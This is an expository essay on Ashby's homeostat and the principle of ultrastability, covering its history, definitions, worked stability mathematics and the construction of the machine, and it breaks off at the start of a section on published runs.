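# Ashby's homeostat and ultrastability: adaptive behaviour without a represented goal

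## What problem was Ashby's theory meant to solve?

The homeostat is an electromechanical machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) completed in March 1948. It had four connected units. When their readings went outside certain limits, the machine kept changing its own wiring at random until the readings stayed within them. Ashby called the principle ultrastability. He thought that brains use it too, and that it explains how an animal comes to behave in ways that suit its surroundings without anyone working out the behaviour beforehand. The machine belongs to the early years of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1947.

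Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, used a kitten and a fire as his recurring example. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer as the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Ashby wanted to know what kind of machine could likewise improve its behaviour without a designer adjusting it.

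Ashby used "machine" in the strict sense that if an animal and its surroundings return to exactly the same state, the same behaviour must follow. He ruled out any vital force. He also refused to explain an action by the good it would later do the animal, which would be circular because the appearance of purpose was what he had set out to explain.

Ashby could explain reflexes by natural selection. A cough clears the windpipe, and animals that coughed badly died out. Learned behaviour was harder to explain because its details cannot be inborn. A trainer can teach a dog to salivate at a bell, then teach the same dog not to. Anyone new to a compound microscope has to learn to push the slide right to bring in an object that already lies too far right. Ashby also argued that humans have far too few genes to specify each connection between neurons. The estimates at the time were about 50,000 genes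 and 10,000,000,000 neurons, and current estimates make the gap wider. The genes could at most fix a few general rules, as the laws of chess do without determining how each game is played.

Ashby used the example of an engine-driver to argue that the rule cannot simply be a property of the single nerve cell. A red signal must lead to the muscle movement that closes the throttle, and a green one to the movement that opens it, yet the neurons in between have no conception of trains. Two separate chains of cells, one per colour, would not be enough, because when the driver crosses to the other side of the cab, the bend of the elbow that used to close the throttle now opens it. The same local activity is now wrong, although nothing about it has changed. Whether a part is acting correctly depends on what the other parts are doing, so nobody can build the machine by specifying correct parts one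 at a time, and the parts have to come into coordination by themselves.

Ashby worked on this privately for years. He read zoology at Cambridge, studied medicine at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and practised as a psychiatrist from 1930. From 1947 to 1959 he was Director of Research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester (Ashby, 1972, *Autobiography*). *Biography*, by his daughter Jill Ashby, describes a journal that he began in May 1928 and kept separate from his daily work. In November 1940 he had an illness that fitted no textbook diagnosis, and came out of it with what he called the essential discovery.

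His first paper on the subject, "Adaptiveness and equilibrium", also dates from 1940. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, calls it the first to bring together the central concepts of the field, though he attributes to it the random search that Ashby added later. The machine followed in 1948 and the book, *Design for a Brain*, in 1952. Ashby rewrote much of the text for the second edition (Ashby, 1960).

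### States, fields and parameters

Ashby chose his terms so that an experimenter could apply them without knowing anything about the inside of the object under study. A variable is any quantity that a pointer on a dial could show, such as the angle of a clock's pendulum, the height of its driving weight, or a rabbit's heart rate. A system is a list of variables the experimenter picks, so it differs from the physical object. The state of the system is the set of values its variables have at one instant.

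When a system is put into some state and then released, it follows a path from state to state, which Ashby called a line of behaviour. The paths from every possible starting state, drawn in one diagram with an axis for each variable, make up the system's field. One of his examples came from dogs that had lost a great deal of blood and then lived on a standard diet. The diagram plotted body weight against the haemoglobin in the blood, and four starting points gave four curves, each showing recovery week by week. Ashby suggested "typical way of behaving" as a substitute for "field".

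The diagram is only useful if each state leads to one path. Blood glucose on its own fails this test, because a level of 120 milligrams per 100 millilitres may be rising or falling. Adding the rate of change as a second variable makes the path more or less predictable. In 1952 Ashby called a system that passes the test "absolute"; his 1960 edition uses the clearer term "state-determined".

Quantities left off the list can still matter. A quantity outside the system whose value affects how the variables change is a parameter. For a pendulum with angle $x$ and angular velocity $y$, and ignoring friction,

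$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\frac{g}{L}\sin x .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the variables, while the length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$ are parameters. Ashby gives figures for two lengths, with the pendulum starting at the bottom of its swing at 147 degrees per second. If the string is 40 centimetres long, the pendulum is moving at 129 degrees per second when it reaches 14 degrees, and according to the equation it turns back at about 30 degrees. If the string is 60 centimetres long, it passes 21 degrees at 121 degrees per second and turns back at about 37 degrees. The pendulum starts from the same state but follows a different path because changing the length replaces the whole field.

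Ashby said that the importance of distinguishing a change of state from a change of field could hardly be overestimated, and most of the theory depends on this distinction. A kitten's state changes when it backs away from a fire, and its field changes when it learns about fires.

### Feedback and stability

The fire acts on the kitten's skin and eyes, these act on its muscles, and the muscles move the kitten, which changes how the fire acts on it. This circular causation is called feedback. Ashby therefore treated the animal and its environment as a single system, and normally used "the system" to mean both. Many laboratory experiments are designed to exclude this feedback. In Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes, for example, the dog's saliva had no effect on the bell. Walking also depends on feedback, although it looks as if the brain simply sends signals to the legs. Tabes dorsalis, a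 disease that blocks incoming sensory signals but leaves outgoing signals intact, badly impairs walking.

Feedback can make a system stable or unstable. In James Watt's governor for the steam engine, a rise in speed throws two spinning weights apart, the weights partly close the steam valve, and the engine slows. If one link is connected the wrong way round, the same rise in speed opens the valve further, and the engine keeps speeding up.

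Textbooks illustrate equilibrium with a cube resting on its face (stable), a cone balanced on its point (unstable) and a sphere on a level table (neutral). Ashby thought these examples misleading in one respect, because they tie stability to objects. A ball photographed halfway down from a ridge to a trough is leaving an unstable position and approaching a stable one, so it makes no sense to ask whether the ball is stable. The question makes sense only for the paths. Ashby therefore defined stability relative to a chosen region of the field. A path that starts inside the region is stable if it never leaves it, and the field is stable within that region if every path that starts there is stable.

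Under Ashby's definition, a stable system need not come to rest. A thermostat set to 37°C and pushed up to 40°C may end up oscillating around 37°C forever, and it still counts as stable as long as it stays within specified limits. Mathematicians today would say that paths cannot escape the region, and would reserve "equilibrium" for a point where all change stops. Ashby uses the word more loosely, and Cosma Shalizi writes in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that he has to read Ashby's "equilibrium" as "attractor". Shalizi also thinks some of Ashby's later general statements are too strong, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle.

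Stability also belongs to the whole arrangement and to no part of it. Take two quantities, each of which would die away to zero if left alone, and couple them:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+2y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=2x-y .$$

If they start equal, both grow without limit, because each increases at a rate equal to its own size. If the $2x$ in the second equation becomes $-2x$, both spiral in to zero, though only the sign of one connection has changed. Ashby made the same point with a gas thermostat, in which heat swells a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a tap, and so on round to the flame. Even after a designer has fixed five of the six links, stability depends on the sixth. Parts connected at random would have an even chance of being stable, and that chance falls as the number of variables grows.

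### From staying alive to being stable

The biological half of the argument starts from homeostasis, the American physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. Ashby's first example is blood glucose. Below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues are starved of their main source of energy, and above about 0.18 per cent, other harm follows. If the level drops under about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. The animal also gets hungry and eats. If the level climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, which makes the liver remove glucose from the blood. Muscles and skin also take up some, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass it into the urine. By opposing these changes, the processes keep the concentration steadier than it would be without them.

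Many textbooks describe homeostasis as working like a thermostat, with the body comparing an actual value against a reference value called the set point. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, trace that narrow picture to the cyberneticists and argue that Cannon's own idea was much broader. Ashby was a cyberneticist, but his account of glucose needs only an upper and a lower limit, with no preferred value in between.

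Ashby called glucose concentration an essential variable, meaning a quantity that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. The essential variables are also closely linked. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too and its temperature falls. Ashby admitted that there is no sharp line between these variables and the rest, but said that a rough order of importance was enough for his purposes.

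Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive "if it maintains the essential variables within physiological limits". He had already rejected the definition that an animal behaves adaptively when it responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" would only mean "as the experimenter thinks it should". By his own definition, the experienced cat behaves adaptively because it keeps its skin at a tolerable temperature, unlike the kitten that walks into the fire or the one that sits shivering across the room.

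The limits on the essential variables define a region of the field, in which every essential variable is within its limits. Adaptive behaviour keeps the system's state inside that region, and Ashby called a path stable if it never leaves a given region. So adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a system that is stable with respect to this region. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The claim that needs defending is the earlier one, that people mean staying within physiological limits when they call behaviour adaptive.

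Ashby's argument works well for the body's automatic regulation and for the behaviour of a thirsty animal. A fish need only swallow, while an antelope has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river, but both are correcting the water content of their blood. The argument is weaker when Ashby goes through the parts of a motor-car to show that civilised life follows the same rule. He includes the brakes, for instance, because they prevent a violent deceleration, but the passenger faces that danger mainly because of the car.

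Another objection is that a theory built on constancy leaves out how active animals are. The psychologist William McDougall contrasted a billiard ball, which stays where it is put, with a guinea-pig that runs back to its hole however often it is turned away. Ashby thought the example supported his theory. Some variables stay constant because others change vigorously, as in any good thermostat, and an animal that keeps returning to one place after every push is stable in his sense.

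Ashby was less sure that survival should be the only measure of adaptation. When Syracuse fell, a Roman soldier killed Archimedes. Ashby wrote that the question of whether the soldier's behaviour was therefore better adapted "is not easily answered", and he left it open. He limited his claim to the simpler animals and excluded behaviour that helps the species survive rather than the individual. This is a large exclusion. A Pacific salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies, for example, has failed to keep any of its essential variables within limits, but few biologists would call it badly adapted.

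"Adaptation" can mean either using a mechanism or acquiring one. A man who shivers in the cold adapts by using a mechanism he already has, which his species acquired over many generations. Learning has the same two stages. A cat that moves nearer to a dying fire is using an arrangement of its nervous system that already works, but a kitten must first acquire such an arrangement. Ashby's theory is about how the kitten does this.

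In a state-determined system, stability can change only when a parameter changes value. Something in the kitten must therefore act as parameters for its behaviour near fire, and their values must change from ones that get it burned to ones that keep it comfortably warm. Ashby illustrated the problem with a thermostat assembled at random, asking how it could rearrange its parts until it held its temperature steady. In his answer, parameters jump to new values when the variables go beyond certain limits, and stop changing once a jump produces a stable field.

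## How can random changes lead a system to stability?

Ashby called a parameter of this kind a step-function, or a step-mechanism in the 1960 edition. It keeps one value for a time, then jumps to another and keeps that. One of his examples is a weight hanging from a strand of elastic. The strand pulls back with a force of $k$ for each centimetre of stretch, and $k$ stays constant while the weight bobs up and down. If the weight stretches the strand beyond a certain length, the strand snaps and $k$ drops to zero. The weight's position and speed follow one field before the break and another after it. A step-function's critical states are the states at which it jumps, here the positions beyond the breaking length.

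Whether $k$ counts as a parameter or a variable depends on which variables the observer lists. If the list contains only position and speed, which Ashby called the main variables, $k$ is a parameter and the system has two fields. If the list also includes $k$, the system has three variables and a single field. Ashby thought this settled an old dispute about whether a machine can be fully determined and still change spontaneously. The complete system is determined, but someone who can see only the main variables will see them follow one regular pattern and then another, and will call the change spontaneous.

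A few step-functions can produce a very large number of fields. Ten two-valued step-functions give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Ashby calculated that a man who used ten new fields every second, day and night for seventy years, would need only thirty-five such step-functions.

### From one field to the next

The system's state follows a path set by the current field. If the path reaches a critical state, a step-function jumps and a new field replaces the old one. The state then follows the new field's path from its current position. The field keeps changing in this way until the path from the current state never reaches a critical state. Ashby called such a field terminal. He called a system ultrastable if it is state-determined and has so many step-functions that running out of new fields is not a practical concern.

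So far the critical states could lie anywhere. To model an animal, Ashby placed them around the edge of a region, so that the state meets one whenever it is about to leave. His worked example has two main variables and runs through four fields:

1. The system starts at a point X inside the region. The path from X leads to the edge and meets a critical state at Y. A step-function jumps.
2. In the second field the path from Y wanders to another part of the edge and meets a critical state at Z. A step-function jumps again.
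3. The third field contains a stable resting point, but the path from Z leads further out of the region. Another step-function jumps.
4. In the fourth field the path from Z runs inward to a resting point. The state stops there, no further critical state is met, and the field stays.

The third field failed even though the system would have settled down in it from other starting points. Whether a field lasts depends only on whether one path, from one point, stays inside the region.

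Ashby (1956) gave a simpler account four years later in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. If two parts of a machine affect each other, the whole can rest only in a state where each part is at rest under the conditions set by the other. Suppose one part is the set of main variables and the other is a switching mechanism that keeps moving while those variables are out of bounds. The whole can then rest only when the main variables are within bounds. Ashby called this a power of veto. The veto limits where the machine can stop but does not guarantee that it will stop, since it could circle forever among bad states. Ashby argued that a designer can make this as unlikely as desired by giving the switching mechanism many states and letting it pass from any state to any other. Even then, at least one of the available fields has to be a good one.

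### Two feedback loops

Ultrastability adds a second feedback loop to the one that already connects the kitten and the fire. The first loop works all the time, while the second acts only when something has gone wrong. If the kitten's skin gets too hot, for example, the second loop changes the parameters that determine how the kitten reacts to heat.

In 1952 the second feedback loop was hard to see because Ashby put the animal, its surroundings and its step-functions into one system and let the main variables run into critical states directly. The 1960 edition separates these parts. In a passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, a primary feedback through the senses and muscles joins an environment and a "reacting part". A second feedback, intermittent and much slower, runs from the environment to certain continuous variables, and from these to the step-mechanisms,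 which change value "when and only when these variables pass outside given limits". The step-mechanisms then act as parameters on the reacting part. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, uses this version to explain the theory and notes that step-functions are only one proposal for how the essential variables might alter the parameters.

Both editions use an aeroplane's automatic pilot to show what the second loop adds. If the plane rolls to the right, the automatic pilot moves the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the same device increases every roll until the plane crashes. An ultrastable pilot would also make the roll worse at first. But when the roll reached a critical state, the connections would start changing, and the first suitable set would bring the plane level. The device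 would then work like any other automatic pilot.

Ashby concluded that an ultrastable pilot could "safely" be joined to the ailerons at random. That is optimistic, since the plane has to survive the growing roll and then every unsuitable connection before a suitable one comes up. His claim that ultrastability simplifies design is sounder. To stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, a designer must adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly, whereas about six general requirements specify an ultrastable system of any size. However, the ultrastable system has to search for stability, and the time this takes rises steeply with the number of variables.

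The second loop has to act before an essential variable reaches a fatal value. Di Paolo asks how such a variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it was essential if the animal survives. Ashby gave a partial answer in 1952, which was that the critical states must lie between the normal values and the fatal ones, so that the step-functions start to jump while there is still time. But then the animal is responding to a warning, which can be absent when the danger is real. Ashby noted that animals spit out strychnine, which is intensely bitter, but have no defence against a tasteless poison. He also cited a medical report on a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. The method also fails when a danger arrives all at once, because the variables go from normal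 to fatal with no warning in between. A stalking cat exploits this by keeping the scene peaceful for its prey until the last moment.

### How many trials the search takes

In mathematical form, Ashby wrote the main variables as $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the step-functions together as $a$. Between jumps $a$ is constant and

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=f_i(x;a),\qquad i=1,\dots,n .$$

The critical states form a surface, $\phi(x)=0$, around the region. When $x$ reaches the surface, $a$ takes new values drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

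The homeostat's values were random only in the sense that they had nothing to do with the problem the machine would face. Ashby copied them from a printed table of random numbers, and once wired in, they were as fixed as any other part. He wrote in 1956 that, to an observer who cannot see the table, the machine seems to hunt at random for what it wants and to keep it once found. He compared the device that triggers the jumps to a tap, which lets in new values while the main variables are out of bounds and shuts when they return.

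Suppose each new field has a probability $p$ of being terminal, whatever came before it. The search ends at the first field with probability $p$, at the second with probability $(1-p)p$, and at the $u$th with probability $(1-p)^{u-1}p$. The average number of fields, counting the one that is kept, is therefore

$$\sum_{u=1}^{\infty}u\,p\,(1-p)^{u-1}=\frac{p}{\bigl(1-(1-p)\bigr)^2}=\frac{1}{p}.$$

This search keeps no record of the fields it has rejected, so the same bad one can come up again. An exercise in Ashby's 1956 book shows how much this can slow a search. Finding one particular card in a shuffled pack of 52 takes 26.5 draws on average when going through the pack in order, but 52 when putting each card back and reshuffling before the next draw.

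With two variables it is possible to work out $p$ exactly. Take the linear system

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a_{11}x+a_{12}y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=a_{21}x+a_{22}y .$$

Its solutions are built from terms of the form $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda^2-T\lambda+D=0,\qquad T=a_{11}+a_{22},\qquad D=a_{11}a_{22}-a_{12}a_{21}.$$

$T$ is the trace of the matrix of coefficients and $D$ is its determinant. The two roots add up to $T$ and multiply to $D$. Every path dies away to zero exactly when both roots have negative real parts, which happens when $T<0$ and $D>0$. Here are three draws of the four coefficients:

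| Draw | $a_{11}$ | $a_{12}$ | $a_{21}$ | $a_{22}$ | $T$ | $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.26 | unstable: trace too high |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.36 | unstable: determinant too low |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.46 | stable |

In the first draw, the state spirals outward. In the second, each variable would die away on its own, but each pushes the other in its own direction so strongly that both grow. In the third, $y$ would grow on its own, but the state spirals in to zero because $x$ now opposes $y$. A rule that rejected every arrangement with an unstable part would have rejected the only stable arrangement.

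If the four coefficients are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative at any given size, a quarter of all draws are stable. Reversing the signs of $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ turns any draw into another equally likely one and reverses the sign of $D$, so $D$ is positive half the time. Reversing all four signs leaves $D$ unchanged but reverses $T$, so half of the draws with positive $D$ have negative $T$. Both conditions therefore hold in 1/4 of draws, the figure Ashby gave for two variables. If every stable field is terminal, the search takes four trials on average, but about one search in eighteen needs more than ten.

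### Why there must be a pause between trials

A stable field is not always terminal, however. Suppose the critical states lie at $x=\pm1$ and $y=\pm1$. If the third draw comes up when the state is at $x=1$, $y=0$, both variables start to fall, the path stays inside the limits, and the system keeps the field. If the same draw comes up at $x=1$, $y=1$, then $x$ at first increases at a rate of $-0.5+0.8=0.3$ and passes its limit. A system that changed its field as soon as a variable passed a limit would discard this one, even though $x$ would rise about 8 per cent past the limit and return inside for good after roughly 1.2 units of time.

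A system that waited two units before judging would keep it. But waiting is risky when the field is bad. In the second draw the deviation eventually doubles every 2.3 units, so a wait of ten units could multiply it about twentyfold. Ashby recognised that changing too fast leaves a trial no time to succeed, and that persisting too long with a bad trial may do serious damage. He built the homeostat so that it could try a new setting only every two or three seconds, and admitted that little was known about the best delays in animals.

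The right delay between random changes depends on how quickly the surroundings respond, and the search for a stable field does not determine it. The delay cannot be left to chance, because the method depends partly on the second loop being slow. Ashby set it himself in the homeostat, and in an animal natural selection or some further mechanism would have to set it.

### How disturbances weed out fragile fields

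A terminal field may still be a poor one, because it has passed only one test. Ashby mentioned fields with a resting point so close to the edge that a slight push would carry the state out. In others the state circles endlessly. In still others, only one path leads to rest and all its neighbours lead away. If the state happens to be on that path, the field is terminal, but it would give an animal almost no protection.

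The search is already less likely to keep a field that works from only a small part of the edge. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere on the edge when a new field arises, the field's chance of being kept is the proportion of edge points from which the path stays inside. A field that works from 90 per cent of the edge is nine times as likely to be kept as one that works from 10 per cent.

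Small disturbances do the rest. In practice something is always jostling a physical system, and a push that takes the state to a critical state destroys the current field and starts a new search. Let $k$ be the chance that a field survives one random push, and let $\varphi(k)$ describe how often the search turns up fields with each value of $k$. After many pushes the mixture settles down when each kind of field is lost as fast as it is replaced. Each push destroys a fraction $1-k$ of the fields of a given kind, so if $\lambda(k)$ is their share in the long run,

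$$\lambda(k)\,(1-k)=A\,\varphi(k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda(k)=\frac{A\,\varphi(k)}{1-k},$$

where $A$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose the search finds two kinds of field equally often, and that one survives 99 per cent of pushes and the other 50 per cent. Their long-run shares are in the ratio of 100 to 2, so the system will have the sturdy kind about 98 per cent of the time.

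The fields that best withstand disturbance have their resting point near the middle of the region, far from every edge. An ultrastable system that is repeatedly disturbed therefore tends to end up holding its variables near the middle of their range, even though its construction specifies only the limits. Ashby compared the way transient fields become negligible to natural selection, in which badly adapted individuals keep appearing but matter less and less over a long period.

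This improvement is limited because the process favours only fields that resist the disturbances the system actually meets. If every push is to the left, for example, the surviving resting points will be those with enough room on their left, and they may sit against the right edge. The process is also wasteful, because the system replaces a fragile field only after that field has failed, and then has to search again through fields that may be worse. Even the sturdy field in the earlier example lasts for only 100 pushes on average.

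### Is ultrastability necessary?

All this supports the claim that ultrastability can produce adaptive behaviour, given enough time and enough good fields. In 1952 Ashby made the stronger claim that "the organism must be ultrastable", and offered a proof.

The proof starts with a pharmacologist testing a drug on a frog's heart. The drug slows the pulse all one day and speeds it up all the next morning. Some quantity must have changed overnight, but it must have stayed constant during each period of testing, because otherwise the results would not have been regular. A quantity that stays constant, changes, and then stays constant again is a step-function.

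The general theorem uses the same reasoning. Suppose that some variables of a state-determined system are visible and others are hidden, and that the visible ones show several fields, each lasting for a while before the next instantly replaces it. While a field lasts, the same visible state always leads to the same path, so any hidden variable that affects the path must be constant. When the field changes, at least one of these hidden variables must change too, and that variable is a step-function.

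The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the fields being separate and the switch being instantaneous. Much learning is gradual. Ashby remarked that a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day, and a parameter that drifts a little every day is not a step-function. He did consider the objection that several hidden variables, none of them a step-function, might together produce a sudden change. He answered that "step-function" describes a way of behaving, so a group of variables counts as one if its joint effect on the system has this form. The theorem then still holds, but we learn little from it about the mechanism inside.

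Once Ashby had shown that there are step-functions, he needed only to add that there are many of them, because his definition of an ultrastable system requires nothing else. By that definition, a large bundle of elastic strands snapping one by one under a load is ultrastable, and its terminal field may be the one in which the load has fallen to the floor. Ultrastability is connected with survival only if the critical states are in the right place, which the theorem does not guarantee.

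Ashby also assumed that the animal adapts by trial and error, which he defined by five conditions. The animal makes trials only when something irritates it. Each trial lasts for a time. Trials continue as long as the irritation does. Each new trial differs from the last, but has no special relation to it and is no better. The first trial that relieves the irritation ends the process. It follows that the step-functions jump only when the essential variables have left their normal range, and the jumps must come before those variables reach their fatal limits. But the five conditions already come close to describing an ultrastable system. Ashby proved that an animal that adapts by blind trial and error is ultrastable. His proof assumes that animals do adapt blindly, which has to be tested by observation.

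A system can also reach stability without blind trials. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a\,x,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=-x^2 .$$

As long as $a$ is positive, any deviation in $x$ grows. If $a$ starts at 0.5 and $x$ is pushed to 0.1, the growing deviation drives $a$ down. Once $a$ falls below zero, the deviation shrinks. Because $x^2+a^2$ stays constant, $x$ cannot exceed about 0.51, and $a$ ends up at about −0.51, where $x$ no longer moves away from zero after a push. The system has moved from an unstable field to a stable one without a random draw or a sudden jump.

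Ashby could reply that over a long enough period $a$ looks constant, changes, then looks constant again, and so behaves as a step-function. The change is still not blind, because $a$ always moves in the direction that helps, and whoever built the system had to know that direction. If the surroundings were reversed, so that $dx/dt=-ax$, the same rule would make $x$ diverge. A random search over positive and negative values of $a$ would work in either case, which is a good reason to use one when nobody knows in advance which way $a$ should move.

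## How was the homeostat built, and what did it do?

Ashby built the homeostat to find out whether a random search of this kind would work in a physical machine. He called his book's argument for ultrastability up to that point "purely logical", and he wanted a test that did not depend on the reasoning being right.

### From the first design to the finished machine

Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, dates Ashby's first journal entry on the machine to 19 November 1946. That month Ashby received a letter from the mathematician Alan Turing, who was designing one of the first general-purpose computers, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Turing (1946) advised Ashby to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine".

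In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Copeland reprints a long extract from the letter, in which Turing wrote that he cared more about modelling the brain than about practical computing. He expected people to run the ACE in a strictly disciplined way at first, which would make it uncritical whenever something went wrong. But nothing in its construction required this. The ACE could also try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them as Ashby had described, and Turing had been hoping to make it do so. A brain might learn by growing new connections between its neurons, and the ACE could model that growth by changing only the data in its memory, not its wiring. At worst, it would run somewhat slower than a purpose-built machine.

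Turing was right that the ACE could in principle imitate the homeostat, and Ashby came to agree. In *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1948) summarised one entry by saying that the ACE could do this if the operator knew the trick. He told Turing much the same in a later letter, which the Archives Hub catalogue summarises. But the ACE was still only a design in early 1947, so Ashby would have had to wait for it.

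According to his daughter Jill, Ashby and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, worked on enzymes during working hours and built the homeostat in their spare time over about three months. They used four surplus bomb control units from the Royal Air Force. On 16 March 1948 Ashby recorded that the machine worked, after wiring mistakes, a short circuit that burned something out, and a delay while they fitted fuses everywhere.

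Ashby's first published account, "Design for a brain", followed in the December 1948 issue of *Electronic Engineering*, and he later reused the title for his book. The Turing Archive in Cambridge has an offprint of the article. According to Jill, a writer for *Time* magazine judged in January 1949 that nobody had yet come closer to designing an artificial brain. Only one homeostat was built. Ashby took it to the University of Illinois in 1961 and left it there when he retired in 1970, and a flood apparently damaged it soon afterwards.

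### One unit

Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The magnet's angle was the unit's main variable, so the machine's four units gave it four main variables.

A wire attached to the magnet dipped into a small trough of water. Electrodes held the two ends of the trough at different voltages, so the voltage in the water changed steadily from one end to the other. The wire therefore picked up a voltage that depended on how far the magnet had swung.

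This voltage went to the grid of a triode, a radio valve in which a small voltage controls a larger current. A constant current flowed towards the valve, which took all of it when the magnet was central and left none for the unit's output. When the magnet swung to one side, the valve took either more current or less, depending on the side, and the difference flowed through the output in the corresponding direction. After some adjustment, the output current was roughly proportional to the magnet's deflection.

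Four coils surrounded each magnet. Three carried the output currents of the other three units, and the fourth fed back the unit's own output. Each current pushed the magnet one way or the other, and the total turning force was roughly the sum of the four pushes.

Each current passed through two controls before it reached its coil. A commutator set the current's direction, which determined whether a swing to the right in one unit would push the next magnet right or left. A potentiometer set what fraction of the current got through. Every connection therefore had a sign and a strength. Each of the four units had four coils, so the machine had sixteen connections and thirty-two controls, whose settings were the parameters that determined its field.

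When the operator switched the machine on, the magnets moved, their movements changed the currents, and the currents moved the magnets again. With some settings, all four magnets went to the centre, and if the operator pushed one aside, the currents brought it back. With other settings, the magnets swung outward faster and faster, which Ashby called a runaway.

### The switches that changed the wiring

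A machine with only hand controls keeps the same field, however bad, until the operator changes it. To make the homeostat ultrastable, Ashby gave each unit a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions. The operator could send any input through the uniselector instead of the hand controls. Each position then set the input's sign and strength to values Ashby had taken from the random numbers in Fisher and Yates's *Statistical Tables*.

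A relay controlled when the uniselector moved. It closed only when the magnet was about 45 degrees from the centre, where the unit's output current became strong enough to close it. While the relay was closed, a separate device interrupted the circuit every two or three seconds, and the uniselector moved on by one position each time. Once the magnet came back inside the limit, the relay opened and the uniselector stayed where it was.

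The homeostat kept its settings while its magnets stayed within 45 degrees of the centre, which left room for a good setting to correct a disturbance. Haug instead describes the machine as changing its settings for as long as the output was not zero. That would have defeated its purpose, because a push briefly moves a magnet off centre even under a good setting, and the machine would then have discarded that setting.

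Four switches with 25 positions each give $25^4=390{,}625$ combinations, and trying them all at two or three seconds each would take between nine and fourteen days. Each uniselector went through its positions in a fixed order, and moved only when its unit's magnet had passed the limit, so successive trials were not independent. The average of $1/p$ trials assumes independent trials and is therefore only a rough guide to the homeostat. A single unit on its own had at most 25 fields, and if none of them had been stable, it would have cycled through them for ever.

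### The equation of motion and the need for friction

For the magnet of unit $i$, at an angle $x_i$ from the centre, Ashby's equation amounts to

$$m\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2}=c\,(a_{i1}x_1+a_{i2}x_2+a_{i3}x_3+a_{i4}x_4)-k\frac{dx_i}{dt},\qquad i=1,2,3,4 .$$

Here $m$ is the magnet's moment of inertia, $k$ is the friction on the moving parts in the water, and $c$ depends on the valve and on the voltage across the trough. Each coefficient $a$ gives the sign and strength of one connection, so $a_{12}$ is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The equation assumes that every force is proportional to its cause, which is only approximately true of real valves and magnets.

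Dividing by $m$, and writing $h=c/m$ and $j=k/m$, gives

$$\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2}=h\,(a_{i1}x_1+\dots+a_{i4}x_4)-j\frac{dx_i}{dt}.$$

The second derivative is a complication for Ashby's theory. It means that the angles alone do not determine what happens next, since a magnet that is passing through the centre at speed will behave differently from one at rest there. The four speeds have to go on the list of variables as well. But if friction is heavy compared with inertia, each magnet almost at once reaches the speed at which friction balances the turning force. The speeds then follow from the angles and can come off the list. With time measured in suitable units, the equation becomes

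$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_{i1}x_1+a_{i2}x_2+a_{i3}x_3+a_{i4}x_4 ,$$

which is the earlier two-variable system with four variables.

So the water had two jobs. It turned the magnet's angle into a voltage, and it slowed the magnet down. Without any friction no setting of the machine would have worked. To see why, look for solutions of the full equation that vary as $e^{\mu t}$. They satisfy

$$\mu^2+j\mu=\lambda ,$$

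where $\lambda$ is a root of the matrix of coefficients, each multiplied by $h$. If $j=0$, then $\mu=\pm\sqrt{\lambda}$, and whenever one of these dies away the other grows. The best possible case is a negative real $\lambda$, and then the magnets swing from side to side for ever. Ashby called the frictionless machine unstable for this reason, although by his own broad definition a swing that never reached 45 degrees would count as stable.

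A little friction may not be enough. If the roots $\lambda$ are a complex pair $-\alpha\pm i\beta$ with $\alpha$ positive, the simplified equation counts the setting as stable, but the full equation does so only if

$$j>\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\alpha}} .$$

The one stable draw of the three earlier examples has $\lambda\approx-0.15\pm0.66i$. With $h=1$, the magnets settle only if the friction $j$ is more than about 1.7. Battle, who later used the same equation to control a robot, notes in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* that both constants may be set to 1 for simplicity. With $j=1$, the magnets would swing more and more widely, and the machine would reject a setting that is stable in the simplified theory.

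In journal entries written after the homeostat was completed, Ashby worked out a way to investigate its friction and asked how well its behaviour corresponded with its settings. He concluded that making $j$ very large was enough to make the two correspond.

### Runs in which the operator reversed a connection

Ashby published the runs as traces over time. One line shows each magnet's movement, and a second line marks each time a uniselector moved to a new position.

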